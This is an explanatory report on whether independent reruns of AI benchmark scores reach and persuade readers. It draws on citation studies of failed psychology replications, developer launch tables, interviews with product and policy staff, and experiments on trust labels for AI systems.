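The calculation assumes complete trust in the new results and treats each person's beliefs as following a bell curve, so some of the caution may have been reasonable. A psychologist may also know of other studies of the same effect, which would justify a smaller change in belief. Readers of benchmark scores usually know of less related evidence, but they have other good reasons for caution, such as unpublished settings.

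### Do corrections reach the people who saw the claim?

McDiarmid's participants were shown the replication results, but in ordinary life people have to find the results themselves, and many don't. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* tracked citations of 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

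A larger study found a clearer effect. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) looked at 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the failure reduced their citations by 14% on average, with the loss growing over time. The two results are compatible, since the smaller sample might easily miss a decline of that size. Most of the citations continued, but citations are a rough measure of belief because researchers sometimes cite a paper to criticise it.

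Benchmark scores stay relevant for much less time than psychology papers, so a decline that builds up over years would come too late. Epoch AI's much lower FrontierMath score for o3 came out about four months after OpenAI's original claim. Developers can also keep using a benchmark after someone finds it faulty, as they did with Humanity's Last Exam. People were more likely to notice when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, because the correction came from the company that had made the recommendation.

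Outside scores do have one advantage over replications in psychology, because leaderboards collect them in one place. A reader who looks up a model will find them even without knowing that a dispute exists. Of the 213 results for GPT-5 that Reuel and colleagues collected, 87% came from third parties.

### Do developers use outside scores?

Developers use outside scores selectively when they launch a model. In September 2026 launches, Meta and Anthropic took some of their rivals' figures from public leaderboards, and OpenAI's table gave GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from the more favourable of ARC Prize's two scaffolds. Türkoğlu's review of open-weight reports found that outside tests of a developer's own model are far from routine.

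A developer can also leave a better outside figure out of its launch table. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. On the coding test HumanEval, Opus led by 84.9% to 67%. Researchers at Microsoft had reported higher scores for GPT-4, which Anthropic mentioned in a footnote, suggesting that better prompts might explain them. Chan read the researchers' code and found that the scores came from a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had scores.

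According to Chan, many people took the table to mean that Opus was significantly better than the version of GPT-4 available at the time. From using both models, Chan thinks Opus really was slightly better. The outside scores corrected the size of Opus's lead, but Chan relied on ordinary use to judge that it was ahead.

### What do buyers and officials ask about a score?

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States (eight in product, eight in research and three in policy) about how they used benchmarks. All three groups used scores to compare models. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score was not enough to decide which model to use. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. One software developer said they had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark.

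People in product and policy roles mostly wanted to know how a model would do at their own task, and several were writing their own tests to find out. This is compatible with the survey of chief information officers that Ganhotra cites, since a buyer can use public scores to shortlist models and private tests to choose among them.

If these 19 people are typical, a rerun that confirms a high score will change few purchases, because buyers would run further tests anyway. A rerun that gives a much lower score could take a model off the shortlist. But the interviews date from September 2024, and the researchers recruited some participants through social media and personal contacts.

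Reuel and colleagues asked more directly about trust when they interviewed technical and policy staff for *Evaluation Cards* between February and April 2026. The paper reports 12 interviews in some places and 10 in others, but its table lists 12 people. Seven had purely technical roles, two worked only in policy, and three did both.

All five policy participants raised the question of who had reported a score. The paper does not report how many technical participants did. Eleven of the 12 participants, including every technical one, were concerned about whether somebody could rerun the test. The exception was a policy assistant to a European politician. The policy participants also stressed that policymakers have little time for technical detail and need a clear conclusion. The tester's identity is a convenient shortcut for them because it takes one line to state and no expertise to understand.

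The near-unanimity about rerunning is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviewers' list of questions included one about what was hardest when comparing models, with "lack of reproducibility" as one of three examples. They also began by presenting their own tool, and they recruited people they or their colleagues knew. They didn't show anyone a score before and after a replication, so they learned what people say they care about, which may differ from what changes their minds.

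### Would people trust an "independently verified" label too much?

Readers with little time would probably learn of a replication from a short label next to the score. No experiment described here tested such a label on a benchmark result. The closest experiments used certificates for imaginary AI products, and their results conflict.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, showed 302 people six uses of AI, from music recommendations to medical diagnosis. A certification label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. In 12 separate interviews, people strongly preferred independent audits. They thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but it did less for worries about the model's performance, which benchmarks measure.

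de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with invented systems, such as one that screens job applications. In the largest, with 846 people recruited to represent the UK population, a label raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Participants learned that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, but they saw no test results. In another of the experiments, a label that also listed seven principles, such as fairness, earned about half a point more trust than a plain one. The list described what the experts had looked for and added no evidence about what they had found.

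The label also reduced trust in the competence of a second, unlabelled system. A similar effect on AI models would penalise those that nobody had yet tested, including many from small developers.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Some got an automated adviser with no stated checks, some got one certified by TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, and some got one with a mathematical proof that it followed its clients' preferences. (A fourth group had a human adviser.)

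| Automated adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| No stated checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 |

The differences could be due to chance. The study could have missed a modest effect on investment, since the data are consistent with the proof increasing it by about €12,000. They are much less consistent with a large gain in trust. The proof made people feel that they understood the adviser better. Learning whether the investment had made or lost money then affected trust much more than either form of checking.

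The results may conflict because Tausch and colleagues told people what each check did not cover. They described the certified adviser with a warning that certification did not ensure it worked correctly, and the proven one with a warning that the proof did not ensure proper standards and processes. De Almeida and colleagues gave no such warning. If this explains the conflict, people will trust a label less when it includes its limits. The studies also differed in country, product and design, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the warning.

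People read more into labels than the labels cover. Tausch and colleagues cite 1999 research on WebTrust, a seal that vouched for an online shop's business practices and security, which found that shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. People may also overrate their ability to judge such marks. In a survey for Amtivo's *Britain's trust problem*, 33% of those very confident of spotting a fake trust mark claimed to know a mark that the researchers had made up, compared with 10% of those not at all confident. Amtivo sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

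A reader who takes "independently verified" to mean that a benchmark score is sound could greatly underestimate the chance of a problem. Suppose the reader initially sees a 20% chance that the developer inflated the score and, separately, a 20% chance that contamination did. The chance of at least one problem is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. The more precise rerun nearly eliminates the first risk but doesn't change the second, so the chance of a problem is still about 20%, but this reader would put it near zero.

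Independent tests can produce very different scores under the same model name. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Reuel and colleagues found one outside score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another of 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the testers may have run different models, but a label that said only "independently tested" would not show that.

Reuel and colleagues worry about a related misreading they call safetywashing, in which a developer presents a complete set of documents as proof of a good test. They avoid grades and pass marks partly for this reason, but accept that they cannot fully prevent safetywashing. In two or three lines, a label could at least list who ran the test, on which version of the model, with whose settings and how many times, and whether anyone had checked for contamination. People might trust such a label less than the single word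 "verified", which would give developers a reason to prefer the single word.
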